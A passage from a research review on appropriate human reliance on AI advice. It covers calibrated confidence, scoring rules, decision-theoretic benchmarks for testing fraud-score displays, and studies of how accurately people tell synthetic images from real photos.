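An older way of scoring how well people use AI advice, described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), also gives credit for cases in which the person and the AI were both right from the start. People can then score well on a test full of easy questions even though they hardly needed to judge the advice.

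People's confidence in their own answers affects whether they rely on an AI, even when that confidence is misplaced. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. On their own, people got 37.0% right. After seeing the answers of an AI they knew was right about 76% of the time, they improved to only 49.8%. Their odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly reports that belief in an AI's accuracy made people more likely to hand it a task, while confidence in themselves made them less likely to.

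Correcting people's estimates of their own performance doesn't always help them use AI advice well. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial improved reliance on AI among people who had overrated themselves but worsened it among those who had underrated themselves.

Agreement can mislead people too. When one of the two AIs in the quiz matches confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. A second opinion is weaker evidence when it relies on the same information as the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for this. Suppose a reviewer and a detector both start from even odds that a photo is synthetic. The reviewer sees a strange reflection and puts the chance at 80%, and the detector also gives 80%. If the detector relied on separate evidence,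 the two odds of 4 to 1 would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%, but if it relied on the same reflection, the chance would still be 80%.

The paper shows mathematically that a person who combined the two sources perfectly would always do better than the AI alone. But if people ignore the overlap between the sources, a good enough AI will do better alone than with them. When the overlap is severe, the AI only has to be better than the person for this to happen.

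### Support that improved decisions

A confidence score can warn people that the AI may be wrong, but it doesn't indicate whether their own judgement is likely to be any better. *"The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?"* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which showing the AI's uncertainty improved neither people's decisions nor their understanding of the AI, compared with showing its recommendation alone. Adding guidance on the strengths of people and the AI significantly increased correct self-reliance and, to some extent, improved decisions overall.

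More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnostic advice with no, moderate or extensive information about uncertainty. Moderate and extensive information both improved people's understanding of the AI, which was linked to more appropriate reliance. The researchers recommend the moderate amount, but their case for it is not strong. The extensive version fell short only in making the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency did not explain how appropriately people relied on the AI.

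The best kind of support also depends on the task. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people harder visual puzzles, on which the AI was right 60% of the time. People alone got 24.6% right. With the AI's answer, they got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding probabilities, a heatmap or a written explanation made no significant difference. In a third experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

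| What people saw on the logic questions | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only people with the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, probably because a reader can check a written argument against the question, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern. But each group had only 20 people, and there was no group without AI, so the experiment can't establish that people and AI together do better than either alone. Explanations helped less in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where they raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons but did not help people tell right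 advice from wrong.

People can also decide in advance which work to leave to the AI. In another part of the quiz matches, players could stop an AI teammate from answering for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by doing this than they would have with their AIs left active, although 73% of these decisions came later than ideal. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

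The quiz teams did achieve complementarity. On the questions they discussed with their AIs, their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They would have scored 77.6% if they had picked a correct AI answer whenever there was one. The setting favoured them, because the players were experts and the question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses. The teams also learned as they played. When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

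Such learning is rare in experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants in most of them were not told how their decisions turned out. Results were somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. The census participants learned the right answer after every case and still gained nothing from the confidence scores, so feedback probably helps most when people have information that the model lacks.

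## Testing whether decision makers read uncertainty correctly

An organisation that shows its staff a confidence score needs to know whether they understand it and whether it improves their decisions. It can't copy an accepted design, because researchers still have no consensus on guidelines, according to *CURE2026*, a summary of a workshop on communicating uncertainty (Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues, 2026).

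Suppose an insurer's model gives half of all claims a 10% chance of fraud and the other half a 40% chance, and both figures are accurate. Staff see each claim's figure and decide whether to pay the claim or investigate it. The insurer could ask staff what they think of the figure, quiz them on what it means, ask them how likely fraud is, or watch what they decide when mistakes have known costs. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

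### Ratings and comprehension questions

Ratings of trust, clarity or preference show whether staff are likely to accept a tool, but not whether they understand it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, note that most studies of uncertainty displays rely on such self-reports or on how accurately people read values from a chart. They warn that satisfaction and confidence may have no clear relationship to how well people use the information, or even a negative one. For example, the flow chart that worked best in the experiment by Shen and colleagues was not rated the easiest to understand. A high trust rating is also a bad result when the model is poor.

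A comprehension question with a right answer, such as "Of 100 claims marked 40%, about how many are fraudulent?", tests whether staff know what the number refers to. But a question's wording can produce the errors it is meant to detect. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, found signs of this in research on the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the strength of a piece of evidence as the odds that the accusation is true. In one experiment, participants read a statement that contained the fallacy and judged whether it was correct. Between 74% and 93% failed to spot the error, depending on how they had received the evidence. In two other experiments, participants gave their own probabilities or odds before and after the evidence, and only 2% to 17% gave answers that fitted the fallacy.

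Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people accepted the statement because its wording resembled the testimony. Asking for a number or an action is therefore safer than asking people to approve a sentence. People who answer well may still struggle to use what they have understood, as did some of the hospital planners tested by Rollwagen and colleagues.

### Paying for honest probabilities

If staff state the probability that each claim is fraudulent, the insurer can see how far they are from 10% or 40%, and in which direction. People may answer carelessly, though, or exaggerate to sound decisive. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which they do best by stating the probability they believe. The quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into a payment, is a common example:

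payment = 1 − (o − r)²

Here r is the stated probability of fraud, and o is 1 if the claim proves fraudulent and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose real belief is p can expect to earn

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The person can change only the last term, (r − p)², which is zero when r equals p, so any other answer lowers the expected payment. A linear rule, which subtracts the plain distance between r and o, doesn't have this property. The table shows what someone who believes there is a 40% chance of fraud can expect to earn if the maximum is £1.

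| Stated probability | Quadratic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60p | 60p |
| 20% | 72p | 56p |
| 40% (honest) | 76p | 52p |
| 50% | 75p | 50p |
| 100% | 40p | 40p |

Under the linear rule, this person does best by reporting certainty that the claim is honest. The quadratic rule rewards truthful reporting, but only weakly near the truth, because an error of ten percentage points costs a penny.

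The rule also assumes that people care only about their average payment. A cautious person might prefer to say 50%, which earns 75p whatever happens. In theory, the binarized scoring rule removes this temptation by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that 76p becomes a 76% chance of winning £1. But in *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found error rates above 40% when participants had clear information on the rule's incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers describing the incentives.

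In the published version of the study, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) report that the false answers tended towards the centre of the scale. When participants chose directly among the payments on offer, most did not choose the one that should have suited them best. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it uses the original data, so it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

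Payment may not always be necessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which complex payment rules did not always produce better answers online than just asking. But payment may help with rare events. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), Atanasov and colleagues found that people judged low-probability events more accurately when paid under scoring rules than when unpaid. Fraud is usually rare, so an insurer has some reason to pay. It could use the quadratic rule but tell staff only that honest answers earn the most on average, and give the formula to anyone who asks.

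Pęski and Stewart (2025) explain in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* that paying people for their stated beliefs can also distort the decisions they make alongside them. Suppose a quiz question has three options, and someone thinks A and B are equally likely and knows that C is wrong. The quiz pays a bonus for a right answer and also pays up to £1, under the quadratic rule, for stating the chance that the chosen answer is right. If the person chooses A, their honest estimate is 50%, which earns 75p. If they deliberately choose C and say 0%, they earn the full £1. Choosing C earns more on average if the bonus for a right answer is less than 50p.

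Hiding the second question until people have chosen would work only once, because they would expect it afterwards. It is better to ask how likely the claim is to be fraudulent, because that probability doesn't depend on what the person decides to do about the claim.

### The rational-agent benchmark

Probabilities show what people believe, but the insurer also needs to know whether they act sensibly. To test this, it must put a cost on each mistake. Suppose an investigation costs 20 and always uncovers any fraud, while paying a fraudulent claim loses 100 and paying an honest one doesn't count as a loss. Paying a claim with a fraud probability of p then loses 100 × p on average, so staff should investigate whenever p is above 20%.

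The benchmark that Wu and colleagues propose compares people with an imaginary decision maker who makes perfect use of the same information. Erlei and colleagues used a similar standard for people choosing between AI systems. The calculation for the insurer has three steps:

1. Without the score, the ideal decision maker knows only that 25% of claims are fraudulent. Paying every claim would lose 25 on average and investigating every claim would cost 20, so the best average loss is 20. This is the baseline.
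2. With the score, the ideal decision maker pays the 10% claims, at an average loss of 10, and investigates the 40% claims, at a cost of 20. The average is 15. This is the benchmark.
3. The difference, 5, is the value of the information. It is the most that anyone could gain from the score.

Staff who took the test lost 18 on average, so they gained 2 of the possible 5, or 40%. If they had lost 21, they would have done worse than the ideal decision maker without the score, and the insurer would have had no evidence from the losses alone that they had learned anything from the score.

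Staff also stated a probability for each claim, so the insurer can work out what they would have lost had they always made the best choice given those probabilities. In this example, that loss is 16. Misreading the score added 1 to their actual loss, and choosing badly given what they believed added another 2. The following numbers of mistakes in 100 claims would produce these losses.

| | 10% claims investigated, of 50 | 40% claims paid, of 50 | Average loss |
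|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal use of the score | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Best choices given staff's stated beliefs | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Staff's actual choices | 12 | 9 | 18 |

A clearer display could recover at most the 1 lost to misreading. Recovering the other 2 might require a simple instruction, such as "investigate above 20%".

These are expected losses, so bad luck doesn't count as a mistake. Paying a claim with a 10% chance of being fraudulent is the right decision even if it later proves fraudulent. In their paper on prediction sets, Hullman and colleagues criticise the common practice of judging decisions by their accuracy after the event, because it ignores the role of luck and treats all errors as equally serious.

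The example takes people's stated beliefs at face value, while Wu and colleagues first recalibrate them. Suppose an employee says 30% for every 10% claim and 60% for every 40% claim, and so investigates everything at a cost of 20. At face value, the whole loss of 5 comes from misreading. But because the employee distinguishes the two kinds of claim perfectly, Wu and colleagues would replace 30% with 10% and 60% with 40%, find no loss from failing to tell the claims apart, and attribute all 5 to poor use of what the employee had seen. Both versions are useful, because the first shows that the employee's numbers are too high and the second shows that the display conveys the difference between the claims.

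The distinction mattered when Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kale and colleagues. Participants managed a fantasy sports team and looked at charts of its predicted scores with and without a new player. They decided whether to pay for the player and estimated how likely the team was to score higher with the player, though they were not paid for accurate estimates. Their decisions came fairly close to the benchmark. They would have earned less by acting on their stated probabilities, but recalibrating those probabilities improved the result considerably. Participants had apparently learned a good deal from the charts but had trouble expressing it as a number. This may be partly because the question did not ask for the chance of winning, on which their pay depended.

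Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. People did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, and no fixed rule connected the two answers. A test that collects only one kind of answer could therefore underestimate what people know.

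### Tests from forensic science

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they present evidence to a court. Many of them recommend stating its strength as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if, say, the suspect left a fingerprint than if someone else did. Researchers test whether people understand the ratio by asking for their odds before and after they hear it:

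effective likelihood ratio = odds after the evidence / odds before it

Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the fingerprint is the suspect's, is told that the likelihood ratio is 100, and ends with even odds. The juror has used an effective ratio of 4. Bayes' rule would have given odds of 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which people received numerical likelihood ratios, and sorted the tests by what a person has to do to pass.

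| Criterion | What a person has to do |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Give more weight to stronger evidence |
| Orthodoxy | Change their odds by as much as Bayes' rule requires |
| Coherence | Avoid logical errors, such as the prosecutor's fallacy |
| Consistency | Give equal weight to equally strong evidence, for example when it comes in different formats |

Most studies found that people were sensitive to the strength of evidence. This is a minimal requirement, however, and people may meet it only when the difference crosses a certain threshold. One experiment used ratios of 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000. People responded about equally to the first two and about equally to the last three, with a jump between 55 and 550. Most other studies compared only two values, usually one on each side of such a jump, so they could not have detected this pattern.

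Orthodoxy was much rarer. After hearing a ratio of one million, people often changed their odds by a factor of less than ten. This was true of numbers and of phrases such as "extremely strong support". An explanation of likelihood ratios barely helped in the one study that tested it: 7 of 232 people who received it updated correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not. (These counts leave out people who started from even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy and Bayes' rule then give the same answer.)

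Some of this apparent failure may come from the tests. If people must answer in whole percentages from 1 to 99, the largest ratio their answers can imply is 9,801, so nobody can respond correctly to a ratio of one million. Seven papers measured belief in the suspect's guilt, although the evidence concerned only who had left a trace. People may also have doubted the expert. In one study, those who had a higher opinion of the testimony gave it more weight, which is reasonable. Morrison and colleagues therefore recommend asking people both what they believe after hearing the evidence and what they would believe if they took the stated ratio at face value. A reviewer who gives a detector's flag little weight may also have misunderstood it or may distrust the detector, and only the second question can distinguish these explanations.

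The results on coherence depended on the format. When an expert described evidence against a suspect as "weak or limited" support, 64% of people treated it as evidence in the suspect's favour. Showing the whole scale of phrases with their numerical ranges reduced this to 32%, and giving only a number reduced it to 13%. Numbers seemed to produce the prosecutor's fallacy more often than phrases did, though the wording of the questions may explain this. Morrison and colleagues found no clear evidence on which formats were consistent with one another, and concluded that existing research doesn't show the best way to present a likelihood ratio.

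### Common design errors

The most basic error is to criticise people's decisions without defining a correct one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that participants must have enough information to work out the best choice, at least in principle. They need to know their options, how the researchers will score each outcome, and the probability of each outcome or enough information to calculate it.

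If the costs aren't stated, two employees could read the fraud score perfectly and still disagree without either making a mistake. One who thinks missed fraud costs five times as much as an investigation will investigate a claim with a 40% chance of fraud, while one who thinks it costs only twice as much as an investigation will pay the claim.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the experiment. Studies that didn't can still show that an explanation or a new display changed what people did, but not that people decided badly.

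Many studies also give people little reason to try. Of the 39 studies, 14 paid everyone a flat rate, and 25 scored answers by a different rule from the one they used for payment. In the insurer's test, staff who are paid for keeping losses down should investigate every claim with a 40% chance of fraud. If the researchers then scored them on accuracy, 60% of those sensible investigations would count as errors, because the claims were honest.

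Even when a study pays a bonus for good decisions, using the display well may raise people's pay too little to matter. Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used displays of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. The original paper reported that with one dot plot, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible payoff. But someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have averaged 90% to 96% of the best possible payoff. Perfect use of the display would have raised that person's pay by only 2% to 7%.

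The insurer can avoid this problem by giving staff 2,500 points for 100 claims and deducting the expected loss of each decision. Staff who made the best possible decisions would finish with 500 points without the score and 1,000 with it.

An unrealistic mix of cases can change the right decision. If only one claim in ten had a 40% chance of fraud and the rest had 10%, the overall rate would be 13%. Without the score, the best policy would then be to pay every claim, at an average loss of 13. With the score, the loss would be 11, so the score would be worth 2. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of claim would overstate its value as 5, more than twice as much.

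The mix of cases in a study can also contradict what participants are told about the model. Hullman, Kale and Hartline found that researchers often told participants how accurate a model had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. The unusually hard questions that Steyvers and colleagues chose may have misled participants in a similar way.

Measures of reliance can also mislead. An acceptance rate alone doesn't account for whether the AI's answers were right, and even a measure of appropriate reliance can give the wrong impression when nobody could have known in advance which answers were wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees the same cases and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. They measure the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely separately from what they call discrimination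 loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose a reviewer and a detector disagree about ten photos. The detector is right about seven, and the photos contain clues to which seven. The ideal decision maker follows the detector on those seven and gets all ten right. The reviewer also follows it on seven, but the detector is wrong about two of them. That means the reviewer also overrules it on two photos it got right, and gets only six right in total. The reviewer relied on the detector as often as they should have, and all four mistakes came from choosing the wrong photos on which to follow it.

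Guo and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law school admission test. Most of the loss in performance came from people accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good.

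The same behaviour can also have different names under different measures. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Reporting the underlying counts avoids this confusion.

Lay volunteers may be a poor guide to how professionals will perform. In a study that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, people judged excerpts from real court cases, some of which contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Forensic-medicine students accepted the excerpts containing the fallacy as correct 69% of the time, forensic-science students 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%. Volunteers are still useful for finding unclear instructions before the organisation takes up staff time.

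### A test an organisation could run

The insurer could test a new display on its own staff as follows.

1. **Set the costs.** Managers agree what a needless investigation and a missed fraud cost, and calculate the probability above which staff should investigate.
2. **Choose the cases.** Use past claims in the same mix as staff see at work. Check on a larger set of past claims that about 10% of those marked 10% were fraudulent, and do the same for every other score.
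3. **Calculate the baseline and the benchmark.** If the score is worth almost nothing on these claims, even a perfect display can't show a benefit. Simulating the test with made-up participants who make plausible errors shows how many real ones it needs.
4. **Recruit the people who will use the score.** Try the instructions on volunteers first, then assign staff at random to the old display or the new one.
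5. **Explain the task.** Tell staff the costs, the overall fraud rate, what the score means and how the test will score their decisions. Ask two or three questions to check that they have understood, such as how many of 100 claims marked 40% are fraudulent.
6. **Collect three answers for each claim.** Staff first decide without the score. They then see it, state the probability of fraud and make a final decision. The first answer makes it possible to see when the score changed someone's mind, but giving it may affect the later ones, so a separate group should see the score from the start.
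7. **Reward low losses.** Base the bonus on the same costs as the analysis. If staff also earn money for their probabilities, use a proper scoring rule and keep that bonus small.
8. **Withhold the outcomes until the end,** unless staff normally learn them soon after each decision. Feedback teaches people how reliable the score is, so a test that provides it may flatter a display that they will later use without it.
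9. **Report the losses beside the baseline and the benchmark.** Show how much staff lost by misreading the score and how much by choosing badly, with a margin of error for each. For claims on which the first decision and the model's advice differed, count separately how often staff followed advice that was right and advice that was wrong.
10. **Repeat the test when conditions change,** for example after an update to the model or a rise in fraud.

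The second step is difficult when fraud is very rare. If one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, a test of 50 claims will often contain no fraud. The insurer can still score each decision by its expected loss, using the claim's checked probability. But the test may still include too few high-risk claims to show how staff handle them. The insurer could add more and tell staff the new rate. That would test whether staff understand high scores, but the average loss would no longer predict what happens at work, where such scores are rare and staff may have stopped expecting them.

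## How accurately people recognise synthetic images

A reviewer who doubts a detector's score can still look at the photo and judge whether it is real. Many studies have tested how well people can do this, usually by showing them a mix of real and synthetic images and asking which are which. Published accuracy ranges from just under 50%, about what guessing would achieve, to about 85%. Part of this range is due to improvements in image generators over the years, but much of it is due to differences in how the tests were designed.

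### Early results, 2022 to 2024

By 2022, people were no better than chance at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested 315 people on real faces and faces made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while a second tries to spot them. Participants were 48.2% accurate, according to a summary in *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025).

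Diffusion models then became the main image generators. They turn random noise into a picture step by step, following a written prompt, and can attempt almost any subject. Their early images seem to have been easier to recognise than the GAN faces. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people correctly identified 66.9% of real photos and 55.8% of synthetic images. Högemann and colleagues also cite Pocol and colleagues (2024), who found that 260 people were 61% accurate with images from the diffusion models Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2.

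Frank and colleagues (2024) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China on images, audio and text. Accuracy on images was slightly below 50%. A meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers and put average accuracy at 55.5% across all media and 53.2% for images. The 95% interval for images ran from 42% to 65%, which is consistent with either guessing or a modest ability to recognise synthetic images. All these figures come from tests of generators that newer models have since replaced.

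### Newer generators

Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz is one of the largest recent tests. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players and found that 62% were correct. The quiz mixed images from several types of generator, and those from GANs, the oldest type, were the hardest to judge. Players misjudged them 55% of the time, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). The researchers attribute the look of an image to a model's training data rather than its architecture, so a generator's age is only a rough guide to how convincing its images are.

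In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, half of them synthetic. Participants judged 63.7% of the pictures correctly. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as the accuracy on synthetic images alone, but that was about 68%.) They recognised 87% of the pictures from the generator Kolors as synthetic, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. They also called 41% of the real photos synthetic, so they found the FLUX.1-dev pictures more believable than real ones. These rates depend on which pictures the researchers chose. With only five per generator, a single picture could change a generator's rate by up to 20 percentage points.

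Pavão (2025) deliberately made the test hard in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. He used captions of real photos of men and women as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The 165 participants averaged 54% accuracy over 233 sessions of 20 images each. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%.

In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data insight from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Das describes 54% as close to chance, which is right if people chose between two images, or if they also called about half of the real photos synthetic. If they called only a quarter of the real photos synthetic, 54% would show a clear ability to tell the two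 apart.

In *DF26* (2026), a study of synthetic video, participants were at chance in telling one generator's clips from real ones. They called 25.2% of that generator's clips fake, and 24.0% of real clips. Recognising only 25.2% of the fakes is therefore not worse than guessing, because viewers would call a flawless fake "fake" about as often as they do a real clip.

Surveys by Conjointly, a company that sells survey software, show a similar decline but are weaker evidence. Conjointly's *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* reports that people recognised 56% of synthetic images in June 2023 and 48% in 2024. Davenport (2025) reports that accuracy among 301 US adults had fallen to chance level by September 2025, but accuracy was already at that level in 2024, when people also identified only 51% of the real photos.

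### Photos submitted as evidence

The test by Tan and colleagues comes closest to the work of a claims reviewer. Their collection, SLED-1400, contains 20 real photos in each of ten categories, such as car damage, spoiled food and delivery scenes. They left out staged and studio-quality photos and kept those with ordinary flaws such as blur and poor framing. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a prompt describing each of the 200 photos, and six generators each made one image from every prompt. The researchers didn't select the best of the resulting 1,200 images.

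The experiment began with 205 people, and 136 finished it. None had forensic training, and most were probably Chinese speakers, since 98% of the written reasons were in Chinese. Each person saw ten real and ten synthetic images on a web page that did not allow zooming, and answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". The researchers had told them that some of the images might be AI-generated.

Accuracy was 64.8% excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", or about 61% if those are counted as wrong. Participants answered "unsure" more often for real photos (94 of the 146 "unsure" answers). They did not improve with practice, scoring 63.2% on the first five images and 64.2% on the last five.

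How well participants recognised synthetic images depended heavily on the generator. In the table, d′ compares each generator's hit rate with the 35.8% of real photos that participants called synthetic.

| Generator | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 1.8 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 62.4% | 0.7 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 0.4 |
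| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | 48.5% | 0.3 |

Participants showed a slight ability to tell images from Flux-2-Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image apart from real photos, although Tan and colleagues call these results indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%. The ability shows when the results are compared with the false-alarm rate, which is how often participants called real photos synthetic. They called images from Gemini 3 Pro Image synthetic 13 percentage points more often than real photos. With more than 200 judgements for each generator, a gap of that size is unlikely to be luck. The gap is still far too small to be of much use to an insurer, since these viewers would miss half of the fakes and doubt a third of the real photos.

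The overall figure also depends on the mix of generators. Without the two whose images were easiest to recognise, the average hit rate would fall from 65% to about 54%. The kind of evidence mattered less than the generator. Across the ten categories, d′ ranged from about 0.5 for receipts to 1.0 for product defects, compared with 0.3 to 1.8 across generators.

Participants called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic, the highest false-alarm rate of any category. Those who made this mistake often cited creases, warped paper or uneven text. These flaws are normal on thermal paper, so advising people to look harder for flaws could make such mistakes more common. In every category, participants doubted more than a quarter of the real photos.

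Slower answers were less accurate. Accuracy was 72.0% for the fastest fifth of answers (median time 12 seconds) and 60.6% for the slowest fifth (median 123 seconds). Pavão found that quick answers were close to chance and slower ones were more accurate. The two results may be compatible, because his participants took only 7.3 seconds on average, less than the median for the fastest fifth in the other study. A few more seconds may help people notice a flaw, while an image that takes two minutes to judge is probably a hard one. Neither study set the viewing time, so neither shows what would happen if people had to look for longer.

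SLED-1400 may understate the problem for insurers. The study used each generator's first usable image, but a fraudster can make 20 versions of a damaged phone and submit the best one. A fraudster can also take a real photo of their own phone and have an AI model add only the crack, which the study did not test. Generators have also continued to improve.

### Why accuracy ranges from 50% to 85%

The highest accuracy, about 85%, comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which used images from July 2025. Pavão's images also showed people and came from a 2025 generator, yet accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower. The date of the generator therefore can't explain the whole range of results.

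Pavão's selection of the most realistic images is one likely reason. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Kamali and colleagues, who tested images that people had selected and unselected images generated from the same prompts. Participants were much more accurate on the unselected set, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*. Testing unselected images shows how well people recognise a generator's usual output, but selected images are closer to what viewers face when someone is trying to fool them.

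The subject of an image also affects how accurately people tell real images from synthetic ones, but studies disagree on which subjects are easier. Players of Microsoft's quiz did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Cooke and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Högemann and colleagues, found the opposite, with 46.6% accuracy on faces and 54.4% on landscapes. The two studies used different images, and a generator that makes excellent faces may make poor landscapes. Results for car-damage photos also vary. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues reported a d′ of roughly zero, while the SLED-1400 results give about 0.9. An insurer therefore can't infer from the subject alone how well its staff recognise fake car-damage photos.

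Some tests show two images side by side and ask which is synthetic. This is easier than judging one image, because the viewer can compare them and knows that exactly one is synthetic. Signal detection theory predicts the difference for a viewer who favours neither answer:

accuracy on single images = Φ(d′ / 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a proportion.

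| d′ | Single images | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 70% |
| 2.1 | 85% | 93% |

DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren't Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows* reports on a self-published survey in which 4,016 Americans saw such pairs and picked the synthetic image 71.6% of the time. By the formulas above, that corresponds to about 66% on single images, close to the 62% in Microsoft's quiz. Only 18% recognised the synthetic picture of the Eiffel Tower, even with a real photo beside it.

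The share of synthetic images in a test can change viewers' overall accuracy even if they judge each kind of image equally well. In *Seeing is not always believing*, people correctly identified a larger share of real photos than of synthetic images. At those rates, their accuracy would be 57% if nine in ten images were synthetic and 66% if nine in ten were real. Viewers who expect many or few fakes may also change how readily they answer "synthetic", which would affect their accuracy on both real and synthetic images.

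Most people who take these tests are volunteers. Pavão's experiment spread through personal and professional networks, and he suspects that his participants knew more about AI than most people. That could raise accuracy, since in *Human vs. AI* (2024) people who reported more experience with AI-generated images tended to recognise them better. People who find the task hard may also be more likely to quit, and about a third of those who began the SLED-1400 experiment quit before the end.

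Accuracy probably depends more on which images people see than on who they are. In the study by Högemann and colleagues, differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, while differences between participants accounted for less than 1%. The odds of a right answer were about 12% lower in each successive older age group, but education and experience with AI tools had no clear effect.

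When images vary this much, thousands of judgements of the same few pictures add little information about pictures in general. The researchers calculated that their 5,200 judgements carried about as much information as 197 independent ones, which gives the 63.7% a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The results of 62% for Microsoft's quiz, 63.7% here and 64.8% for SLED-1400 are therefore too close to tell which group of viewers was better or which images were harder.

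### Opposite errors behind similar averages

Two groups of viewers can have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. The averages in this table give equal weight to real and synthetic images.

| Study | Real images called real | Synthetic images called synthetic | Average | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocol and colleagues | 68.5% | 52.6% | 61% | +0.21 |
| *Seeing is not always believing* | 66.9% | 55.8% | 61% | +0.15 |
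| Pavão | 55.8% | 51.8% | 54% | +0.05 |
| Tan and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.4% | 65% | −0.02 |
| Högemann and colleagues | 59.1% | 68.2% | 64% | −0.12 |

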